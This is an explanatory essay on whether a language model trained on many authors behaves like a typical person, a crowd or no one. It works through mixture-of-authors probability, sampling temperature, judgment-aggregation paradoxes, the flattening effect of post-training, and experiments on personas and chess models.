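# Whether a language model trained on many writers behaves like a typical person, a crowd or no one

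## From many writers to one model: the question and its terms

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability it assigns to whatever came next in each passage. Millions of people wrote those passages, including reporters, novelists, programmers, preachers and people arguing on forums. A single network is trained to predict them all, even though the writers disagree with one another about politics, God and whether strangers deserve trust.

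Chatbots built on such networks answer in the first person, and researchers now give them personality inventories, opinion surveys and moral dilemmas, much as they would to human volunteers. It isn't obvious what the results describe. The network might resemble a typical member of the population that wrote its training text, or it might resemble the whole population, including its disagreements. It might also have no views or temperament in any useful sense, only patterns in how it answers test questions.

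Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model is "not even trained to mimic a person" but learns to mimic "a group of people with individual capacities, predilections, and biases". They were studying skill, where a group is often an advantage because one model can learn cryptography from cryptographers and law from lawyers. Convictions are harder to combine, since one person can know both subjects but can't easily believe both that God exists and that God doesn't.

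### Training, post-training and sampling

The network receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which is the probability of each possible next token xᵢ given the context, meaning all the tokens so far. A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token.

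A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. It can also recognize who wrote a text. Given 143 words of a new article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named him as the author, though it imitated his prose poorly.

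Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjust the network until it writes the assistant's turns the way they want. Understanding AI describes the method that OpenAI published in early 2022. The company first trained the model on chats that people had written (supervised fine-tuning), then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses, and used reinforcement learning to make the model produce more responses like the ones they ranked higher.

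This later training uses far less data than the first. For Olmo 3, a model family whose makers publish their data, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to 1. The two stages are less distinct than their names suggest, though. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the base model also goes through a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, which mixes millions of web pages with machine-written reasoning and instruction examples. So the crowd of writers behind a present-day base model includes some machines, and the model has already been trained on some assistant-like text before post-training begins.

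The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. Usually the software picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. One complete run is called a sample, or draw. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before each pick. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 and "disagree" 0.4. At temperature 1 the probabilities don't change, and about 40 draws in 100 produce "disagree". At 0.5 that falls to about 31. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so "disagree" never appears. A researcher who tests only at temperature 0 can therefore mistake a divided set of answers for a single firm opinion.

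### Dispositions, characters and two kinds of consistency

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Calling a glass fragile means that it would probably break if someone dropped it, which can be true even if nobody ever does. Dispositions of character have the same form, in that a given situation would probably lead to a given behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the psychologist's sense, for the tendencies that shape responses in social situations. The general definition doesn't require feelings or wants, so we can apply it to a language model without settling whether the model has any.

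Attributing a disposition to a model requires some care about circumstances, which for a model are the whole context. The same base model may be disposed to praise fasting after two paragraphs of a sermon and to mock it after two paragraphs of a sceptics' forum. The claim that the model is disposed to praise fasting is therefore incomplete without the context.

One thing that changes between those contexts is the persona, a character with traits, beliefs and aims that the model can write as. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a woman named Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. David has a motive for keeping Linda out of the job, but it would be strange to attribute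 that motive to the network. Marks and colleagues similarly distinguish a chatbot's network from the Assistant, the persona that post-training makes the default speaker in a chat.

Within-context consistency is agreement among a model's outputs in one document or conversation. Between-context consistency is agreement across separate conversations or under different prompts. A person normally has a fair amount of both. Andreas argues that a model of many authors can have the first without the second, because each document had an author with more or less coherent beliefs, but the collection as a whole has no such author. In his view, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any disputed proposition.

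### One survey item, ten people and four imagined models

A small example shows how to tell the three answers apart by their predictions. It uses two survey items, "Most people can be trusted" and the reverse, "Most people cannot be trusted", each rated from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. Ten people answer both items. Four imagined models answer each item ten times at temperature 1, with a fresh conversation for every answer. All the numbers are invented, and the people are more consistent than real ones, since someone who gives 6 to one item always gives 2 to the other.

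| Who answers | "Most people can be trusted" | Average | Standard deviation | Average on the reversed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Typical person | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Crowd | 6, 3, 5, 7, 5, 4, 6, 2, 5, 6 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| No one | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Overshoot | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

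A model that behaves like a typical person gives nearly the same answer on every draw, keeps to it when the question comes up during a chat about cooking, and lands close to the human average. Its consistency should be judged against that of people, who also change their answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, and the participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample would have been right 59.3% of the time, which suggests how poorly a typical person represents actual people. Some questions have no typical person. If half the population answers 1 and half answers 7, a model that always answers 4 matches the average exactly but gives an answer that nobody in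 the population gave.

If a model behaves like a crowd, its answers should differ from draw to draw about as much as people's answers differ from person to person. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 is a match, and a ratio below 1 indicates flattening, meaning that the model's answers vary less than those of the people they are meant to represent. The crowd in the table has a ratio of about 0.93, and the typical person 0.29.

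Spread in the answers isn't enough to show that a model behaves like a crowd, because rolls of a die are spread out too. A crowd model's answers should also be consistent within a context. If both trust items appear in one conversation, a crowd model that answers 6 to the first should answer about 2 to the second, as if one member of the crowd were filling in the form, whereas a die's first roll has no bearing on its second.

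Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, distinguish emulation, where the model answers as individuals and the answers add up to a distribution, from estimation, where it states the percentages directly. Only emulation bears on whether a model behaves like a crowd. A model, like a pollster, could accurately report that 20% of people chose 7 and still answer 5 every time someone asks for its own rating.

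The "no one" row looks the same as a very steady typical person until the items are reversed. Then the model agrees that most people can be trusted and agrees just as firmly that they cannot. Its answers depend on the form of the question rather than its content (it may favour one number, the upper end of the scale or whichever option comes last). Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate content from form with simple arithmetic. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, here 4, F the average answer to items worded one way and R the average answer to the reversed items. The estimated trait is m + (F − R)/2, and the estimated bias towards one end of the scale is (F + R)/2 − m. The estimated trait is 5 for the ten people, with no bias, and 4 for the "no one" model, exactly the midpoint, with a bias of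 1.

The method attributed 81–90% of the variation between 56 post-trained models on a 300-item personality inventory to bias, compared with 9–16% among some 21,000 people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. This is strong evidence against using such questionnaires to measure personality differences between models. It is weaker evidence that models have no personality, since a trait that all 56 shared would not appear as a difference between them. In *Machine individuality*, Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate words on 14 scales and found that 16.9% of the variance came from stable reactions of particular models to particular words, separate from bias and noise, which amounts to a slight personality.

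A fourth possibility is overshoot, where a tendency, bias or group difference is stronger in the model than in the people. The ten people lean one point from the midpoint towards trust, and the model in the last row leans 2.8 points the same way. Its reversed answers mirror the first set, so it is responding to the content, but too strongly. A model can also exaggerate differences between groups. If the five older people average 5.6 and the five younger ones 4.4, the gap is 1.2 points. A model that answers 6.2 when told to write as an older person and 3.8 as a younger one gets the direction right but doubles the gap.

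A real model doesn't have to fit just one row. It could behave like a crowd on politics, like a typical person on table manners, and like no one when filling out a badly designed form.

### Why the base model and the assistant need separate verdicts

"The model" can mean the network before or after post-training, and the two can give opposite results. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), one matched pair of models had to choose one of thirty whole numbers. The base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178, while the post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Ten draws from the base model would normally produce a mixture of numbers, but ten draws from the post-trained version would all be 15 about 93% of the time. Post-training therefore changed which answer was most likely, as well as concentrating the probability on one number.

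Opinions show a similar pattern. Ziaei had models answer the World Values Survey as thousands of briefly described respondents. The spread of answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was 1.22 times the human spread. The first stage of post-training cut this ratio to 0.59 while raising accuracy by less than one percentage point. These answers were generated at temperature 0, so the spread is across described respondents, not repeated draws. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the result in two models trained further on the survey itself.

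Taubenfeld and colleagues found much the same with repeated draws from 25 assistants. They sampled 20 responses to each of about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, telling the models to commit to one course of action. On dilemmas that split ten human judges evenly, a model's responses still agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten responses per question and found an average of 9.26 distinct clusters for a base model and 3.58 for its post-trained version. It grouped responses by shared word pairs, so different clusters may hold the same answer in different words.

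Still, base models do not reproduce a crowd faithfully. Ziaei's had too much spread, and those in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) were unreliable at matching a stated distribution, though post-training made them worse. Whether the base or post-trained version looks more human also depends on the task. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three matched pairs on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center. The base models were better at emulation in every pair, while the post-trained models were generally better at estimation. When the post-trained models wrote as members of different groups, they exaggerated the differences between those groups about twofold. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tend to be more accurate on questions that divide people, while post-trained models tend to be less accurate on them.

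Researchers can therefore find a "crowd" in a base model and a "typical person" or "overshoot" in its assistant, and both findings can be correct. For the most capable systems, nobody outside the companies can compare the two because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note, the developers do not release the base versions.

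## Why a mixture of authors need not have one set of beliefs or values

Next-token training does not settle disagreements in the training text. It penalises the network at every token, and the penalty grows steeply as the probability the network gave to the actual next token approaches zero. Suppose a context appears many times, followed by "agree" in 60% of cases and "disagree" in 40%. A network minimises its average penalty by assigning them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Assigning all the probability to "agree" would do much worse, because the penalty would be huge each time "disagree" came up. The ideal base model therefore reproduces the split, and whether it has beliefs of its own depends on what happens when many such splits combine.

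### A weighted sum over authors

Imagine producing a body of text in two steps, by drawing an author at random from a population and then letting that author write. The resulting probability distribution over texts is a mixture. For text produced in this way, the best possible prediction is

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c)

In this formula, c is the context, x is a possible continuation and a is an author. The vertical bar means "given", so p(x | c) is the probability of the continuation given the context. The sign Σₐ means that we add up the expression after it for every author in the population. That expression multiplies p(x | a, c), the probability that author a would continue the context with x, by a weight, p(a | c), the probability that a is the writer given the context.

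The weights come from Bayes's rule:

p(a | c) = p(a) · p(c | a) / p(c)

Here p(a) is the author's weight before any context, and p(c | a) is the probability that this author would write the context. The denominator p(c) is the sum of p(a) · p(c | a) over all authors, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1. An author gains weight when the context is more typical of that author than of the others.

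Training weights authors by how many tokens they wrote, so p(a) is an author's share of the text. Someone who posted a thousand comments starts with a thousand times the weight of someone who posted one comment of the same length. Even a perfect mixture would represent people only in proportion to how much they wrote.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, use a version of this formula in which a hidden "task" replaces the author. In Andreas's account, each author has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes words that carry out the intention. The training text contains only the words, but a network can predict them better by inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. His example is a text that sets out to present the best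 evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who believes it would think.

### Believers and sceptics

Suppose that half of the training text comes from believers, who endorse each of ten claims about the paranormal with probability 0.9, and half from sceptics, who endorse each claim with probability 0.1. Within each group, an author's answers to different claims are independent. A model that matches this mixture exactly responds to the ten claims one after another, at temperature 1.

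For the first claim, the probability of an endorsement is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5. If the answer is an endorsement, it becomes part of the context, and the believers' weight rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9. The probability of endorsing the second claim is then (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. After two endorsements, the believers' weight is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

| Answers in the context so far | Weight of the believers | Probability of endorsing the next claim |
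|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One endorsement | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Two endorsements | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Three endorsements | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| One rejection | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| One endorsement and one rejection | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The odds that the author is a believer start at 1 to 1. Each endorsement multiplies them by 9, and each rejection divides them by 9. The probability that the author endorses the next claim never goes above 0.9, because even an author who is certain to be a believer rejects one claim in ten.

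Two answers agree 82% of the time if they come from the same conversation, but only 50% of the time if they come from separate ones, because each conversation starts with a new coin flip. A believer's answers would match 82% of the time whether they came from one interview or from two on different days. So the mixture is as consistent as a person within a conversation, but its answers in separate conversations agree no more often than chance.

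In documents that cover all ten claims, the model endorses five on average, but it endorses exactly five in only about one document in 670. If it decided each claim by a separate coin flip, that would happen in about a quarter of documents. In 93% of documents, it endorses at least eight claims or rejects at least eight.

Setting the temperature to 0 would hide all of this. If believers wrote 51% of the text instead of 50%, the probability of endorsing the first claim would be 0.508, so the software would always endorse it and then endorse the other nine. Someone who tested the model this way would see ten endorsements in every conversation. The model would look like a single fervent believer, more uniform than the actual believers, and the tester would see no sign that sceptics wrote 49% of the text.

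### What the model as a whole believes

This is why Andreas doesn't expect the model as a whole to have beliefs about disputed propositions. On his account, only the individual agents that the network models in a particular context have beliefs. He disagreed with earlier researchers who had attributed beliefs to whole language models and tried to make those beliefs more consistent. If he is right, the model is inconsistent between contexts because it accurately predicts people who disagree, not because its beliefs are defective.

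He also points out that the network does not start a text committed to any set of beliefs. Information about the speaker enters the context gradually, as the software samples each token. In the ghost example, random sampling determines whether the first answer is an endorsement, and that answer then counts as evidence about who is writing, whereas a person doesn't learn her own view of ghosts from a random choice.

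An early experiment that Andreas discusses fits this account. It used TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built from questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, roughly 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the network could evidently produce some of the correct answers all along, and whether it did depended on who seemed to be writing. The 42% of answers that were still not truthful under the best prompt could reflect either missing knowledge or a failure to keep answering as the professor would.

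Under this argument, a mixture still has many dispositions. After one endorsement, the model in the example will probably endorse the next claim. This tendency is stable, and it has the if-then form of any disposition. But the mixture lacks the kind of disposition we usually mean when we call someone a believer, which holds regardless of what the person was just reading.

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than an individual with its own values. They support this with questionnaires that they gave to chatbots in varied contexts. The metaphor comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a superposition of several states until a measurement leaves it in one of them. In their view, a prompt acts as the measurement. They add that any use of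 a language model induces some perspective, since even the choice of language affects the cultural values in the answers. They attribute the effect to training text that people wrote from many perspectives.

"Perspective" is a broader term than "character", because a text can have a perspective without a narrator who has a personality. Machine-generated log files and programs written by thousands of people are examples. The broader term is a useful correction to talk of "authors", since much training text has no single author. Andreas likewise calls his own story about writers a simplification.

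The analogy with quantum physics is limited. Superposed quantum states can interfere with one another, whereas the probabilities in the mixture formula only add up. The collapse is also gradual. After one endorsement the sceptics still have a tenth of the weight, and a rejection after that brings them back to half.

### Averages and majorities

Averaging a model's answers need not reveal a single mind, because an average can be a view that nobody holds, and it can also contradict itself. Suppose one author thinks a town has 2,000 households of six people each, and another thinks it has 6,000 households of two. Both conclude that 12,000 people live there. Their average estimates are 4,000 households and four people per household, which would make 16,000 people, but their average estimate of the population is 12,000.

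Majority views about values can also be inconsistent. Suppose three authors each wrote a third of the text, and each ranks three values by which matters more when they conflict. Ann ranks honesty above kindness and kindness above loyalty. Ben ranks kindness first, then loyalty, then honesty. Cleo ranks loyalty first, then honesty, then kindness. By two votes to one, honesty beats kindness, kindness beats loyalty and loyalty beats honesty. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each author's ranking is consistent. In *Social Choice Theory*, List traces this paradox to an essay the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785.

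A base model that matched these three authors would produce the whole cycle at temperature 0 if it were asked about each pair of values in a new conversation, because it would give the majority answer every time. At temperature 1, three answers from separate conversations would form a cycle, in one direction or the other, a third of the time. Three answers from a single conversation would not form a cycle, because only one author could have given the first two, and the third would follow from that author's ranking.

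Condorcet's example concerns one way of voting, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) sets out his result, which applies to rankings of three or more options. No method of combining individual rankings can always produce a consistent collective ranking and also meet four conditions. The method must work for any combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options solely by how individuals rank that pair, and have no dictator whose preferences always prevail.

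Combining people's beliefs can also produce a paradox, called the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) introduces it with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable. The law holds the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

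| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, yet the majority accepts that there was a contract and a breach, accepts the law, and rejects the conclusion that follows. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so each point has majority support. Together the points lead to the conclusion that the employees should give up the pay rise, but all three oppose doing so.

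List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. They consider procedures that accept any combination of rational individual judgments, give every individual equal weight, and decide each proposition in the same way, using only people's judgments on that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under deduction (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). A group has to give up at least one of these requirements, for instance by voting only on the premises and accepting what they imply.

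Asking each question in a fresh conversation at temperature 0 amounts to taking a separate majority vote on each, so an exact mixture of the three judges would say that there was a contract and a breach but that the defendant is not liable. Asking all the questions in one conversation removes the contradiction but can make the verdict depend on their order. Suppose that judge 3 wrote 40% of the text and the other two 30% each. If the contract question comes first, the answer is yes, which rules out judge 2. Judge 3 now outweighs judge 1, so the mixture answers yes on breach and liability too. If the liability question comes first, the answer is no, which rules out judge 3. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, describes the same dependence in groups that settle linked questions in sequence, and warns that it gives power to whoever sets the agenda. With a chatbot, whoever writes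 the prompt has that power.

### Whether the mixture is simply unsure

List's review also contains the best objection to the argument so far. The impossibility results apply to all-or-nothing judgments, not to probabilities. If each judge assigns coherent probabilities to a set of propositions, meaning probabilities that obey the usual axioms, any weighted average of their assignments is also coherent. A mixture is such an average. In the original case with equal weights, it gives probabilities of 2/3 to a contract, 2/3 to a breach and 1/3 to liability, and one uncertain judge could consistently hold all three. The mixture could therefore be said to have a single set of beliefs and merely be unsure.

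A mixture of authors can be coherent, and the discursive dilemma does not prove otherwise. But its probabilities are about what someone will write, so they change with evidence about who is writing. Suppose that believers in the paranormal are three times as likely as sceptics to use an exclamation mark in their opening sentence. One exclamation mark then raises the believers' weight from 0.5 to 0.75 and the probability of endorsing the claim that dreams foretell events from 0.5 to 0.7. Punctuation has no bearing on whether dreams foretell events, so a person who was unsure whether they do would ignore the exclamation mark.

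A person who is unsure about a claim tends to write that she is unsure. An even mixture of believers and sceptics seldom produces such a sentence, because believers and sceptics seldom write one. Half of its answers confidently endorse the claim and the other half confidently reject it. Calling this uncertainty would give the word a different meaning from the one it has for people.

### Where the authors agree

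None of this applies where the authors agree. If believers and sceptics all endorse the claim that Paris is in France with probability 0.99, the mixture does too in every context, however the weights shift. Authors can also share values and habits. Most writers, whatever their politics, treat cruelty to children as wrong and expect some thanks for a favour, and a mixture of their writing would have these dispositions in nearly every context. A base model could therefore behave like a typical person in the many ways people are alike, and like a crowd in the rest. However, agreement in writing can differ from agreement in the population, since people rarely write down what everybody takes for granted, and some views attract far more writing than their share of supporters would suggest.

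A group's majority judgments can also be consistent without full agreement. List shows that majority judgments on three linked claims, such as those before the court, must be consistent if more than two thirds of the group supports each claim. Any three majorities that large share at least one member. That person accepts all three claims, and since each individual's judgments are consistent, the claims can't contradict one another. The guarantee doesn't cover the judges because each of their majorities is exactly two thirds.

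Another safe case arises when people can be ordered along one dimension, such as left to right, so that on every proposition all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The majority's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. If everyone had written the same amount, an exact mixture of such a population, questioned in fresh conversations at temperature 0, would give the answers of that real person. Whether a base model resembles a typical person or an incoherent committee may therefore depend less on how much its authors disagree than on whether they disagree along one dimension or several.

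### How far a real network follows the formula

A neural network uses the same internal numbers for all its authors, so an adjustment that improves its predictions of one writer also changes its predictions of others. It picks up features that many writers share. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, which contradict one another but mostly make sense individually. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, although the training text did not include star ratings. When the researchers fixed this unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews.

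Yan and colleagues tested how closely a network follows the formula in a setting where they knew the right answer. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences of rolls from biased dice. Each sequence came from one die in a fixed set, and the network's input included the rolls but not which die produced them. For dice from the training set, the network's internal state was close to a weighted blend of directions, one per die, with weights close to those given by Bayes's rule.

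The result was different for dice outside the training set. The formula has no term for such dice, so an exact mixture could only blend the ones it already had. Networks trained on a sufficiently varied set did better by predicting from the frequencies of the rolls so far, and they made this calculation in a nearly separate part of their internal state. By analogy, a base model could write as somebody unlike any of its authors, so the mixture is a poor guide to the limits of what the model can do. The analogy is limited, though, because Yan and colleagues found that their account broke down for sequences with long-range structure that no short summary captures, and essays and novels have more of that structure than dice rolls do.

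Full-size language models also follow the formula only roughly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) tested post-trained models by giving them growing numbers of example answers in the style of an unusual persona. The models' own answers shifted slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Bayesian updating predicts this S-shaped curve when a persona starts with a low weight. However, each further example counted for less, whereas in the exact formula every endorsement multiplies the odds by the same factor of 9. The researchers also fitted their curve to the models' behaviour, so the close match supports the general shape of the account but does not show that the networks carry out the calculation.

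*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports a clearer departure. It tested language models for the martingale property, which a Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. The property means that the predictor's own sampled answers should not, on average, shift its later predictions in any direction. In the example of the believers and sceptics, the probability of an endorsement is 0.5 before the first answer and either 0.82 or 0.18 afterwards, with equal chances, so the average is still 0.5. The language models of the time satisfied the requirement over short runs of their own output, but their predictions drifted over longer runs.

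Such a drift does not belong to any author in the mixture, and neither does a habit of picking the last option on a form, or any other tendency that arises because the model uses one set of numbers for every author. The mixture argument gives no reason to expect these network-wide tendencies or to rule them out. Its only claim is that disagreements between authors will not, by themselves, average out into a point of view.

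### What post-training could change

The argument also applies only to training that rewards predicting many people. Post-training rewards particular responses, which could change the formula in two different ways. One is to change the starting weights, p(a), so that a single character, the Assistant, begins almost every conversation with nearly all of the weight. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives tentative evidence of this. It measured how improbable text written in character as someone else was to a post-trained model. Without a prompt announcing the character, the opening tokens were very improbable, and the gap narrowed over several dozen tokens, as if weight were moving from the Assistant to the new persona. The paper calls this Bayesian reading speculative.

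If only the weights changed, the context could still raise the weights of the other characters. Suppose an Assistant who shares the sceptics' views starts with a weight of 0.999 and the believers start with 0.001. By the exact formula, four endorsements in the context would raise the believers' weight to 0.87.

Post-training could instead change what each character would write, p(x | a, c), or add a character who appears nowhere in the original text. It also adds the judgments of many more people, who, as Kovač and colleagues observe, have different backgrounds. The majority preferences of the people who rank responses can be circular, as Ann, Ben and Cleo's are, and a training method that gives each response a single score then has to contradict at least one of those preferences.

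A long context could help distinguish the two changes. If post-training changed only the starting weights, several pages of a believer's writing should produce the same believer as in the base model. If it changed the characters themselves, the believer would still sound different, however long the context.

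## Training experiments with a known crowd of authors

Nobody can list everyone who wrote a web-sized training set, so researchers can't compare a model trained on one with the exact mixture of its authors. Several researchers have instead trained networks on text from authors with known beliefs or skills. These experiments test whether a network recovers the individual authors and whether it is better or worse than they are.

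### An encyclopedia by three kinds of believer

In one of the simplest experiments of this kind, Andreas generated 10,000 articles for an imaginary encyclopedia and trained a small network on them. The encyclopedia has equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its one author believes, without labeling the author's type.

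He then sampled new articles from the network. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. The true share of each type was a third, so the network closely matched the mixture. It learned the muddled authors about as readily as the consistent ones, since next-token training rewards predicting both.

Andreas also found that a simple linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When he set the network's starting state to its average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time and otherwise wrote as an O-type author. What the network wrote therefore depended on its representation of the author's type. The network as a whole held no position on the encyclopedia's disputes, but changing its starting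 state usually made it write like a committed A-type believer.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real prose than a list of beliefs. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal state in one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new, smaller network on the documents alone. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the nudging worked could identify the current direction 76% of the time. A linear readout of the new network's internal state identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing. Some of that accuracy was unrelated to the nudging, because a network trained on ordinary text from the same model also beat chance. Still, the result suggests that networks can track a hidden influence on natural-looking text, though less accurately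 than the ideal observer.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network can predict what an author would say on a new topic, using invented authors who wrote arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and every equation began with its author's name. Three authors wrote equations with all four operators. Four new authors used only three, and the researchers tested what the network would write for them with the fourth.

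In one version, two of the three established authors were truthful at least 80% of the time with every operator, and the third was truthful at most 20% of the time. The network gave mostly true answers for a truthful newcomer and mostly false ones for an untruthful newcomer. In another version, each established author was truthful about two operators, with little overlap, and the network's answers followed no clear pattern. It even gave false answers for the most truthful newcomer, because the established author who most resembled that newcomer was wrong about the fourth operator.

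A network can therefore extend a character to a new topic only if the relevant traits are correlated in the population. For example, a model can infer that an author is honest with their friends from their honesty about money if people who have one trait usually have the other. But it can't use an author's kindness to predict their view of the death penalty if kind people are evenly split on it. Joshi and colleagues also found that the network's last layer encoded both the true and the false answer, whichever author was writing. They suggest that the network computes both and then selects the one that fits the author.

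### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Chess moves are easier to rank from better to worse than beliefs are. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates its players on a scale called Glicko-2. They trained three networks, each on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks were given the moves as text and the result of each game, but not a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, the researchers had them play three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if a network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

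At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the first at about 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the available points, so the first network's improvement over its training players was large. The improvement appeared only at low temperatures, and the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

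*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports what seems to be an earlier case, in which a program called Maia, trained to play like people rated around 1100, had a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, low temperature is necessary. Suppose there are k players, and each is equally likely to be the one who faces any given position. At temperature 1, an exact mixture makes each move with the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs:

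R(mixture) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ

Sampling a move from the mixture is like picking a player at random and letting that player move. On average, this can't be better than always picking the best player, because an average can't exceed the largest number averaged.

Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities, so the proof no longer applies. In a position with one good move and two blunders, one player might make the good move 40% of the time and the first blunder 60%, while another makes the good move 40% of the time and the second blunder 60%. An equal mixture of the two gives the good move 40% and each blunder 30%. At temperature 0 the software always plays the good move, although each player usually blunders.

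### How low temperature turns a lead into unanimity

A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T because the software divides every token's score by T before converting the scores to probabilities. Without that division, a token with score z has a probability proportional to eᶻ, and e^(z/T) is the same as (eᶻ)^(1/T).

With only two options, p and q, the rescaling cancels out of the odds, leaving

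new odds = (p / q)^(1/T)

A 55/45 split has odds of about 1.22 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 1.49 to 1, which is a 60/40 split. At temperature 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the odds become 7.4 to 1, or 88/12. As the temperature approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and the leading option's share approaches 100%, however small its initial lead. The table includes the chess position above for comparison.

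| Temperature | Leading option in a 55/45 split | Good move in a 40/30/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

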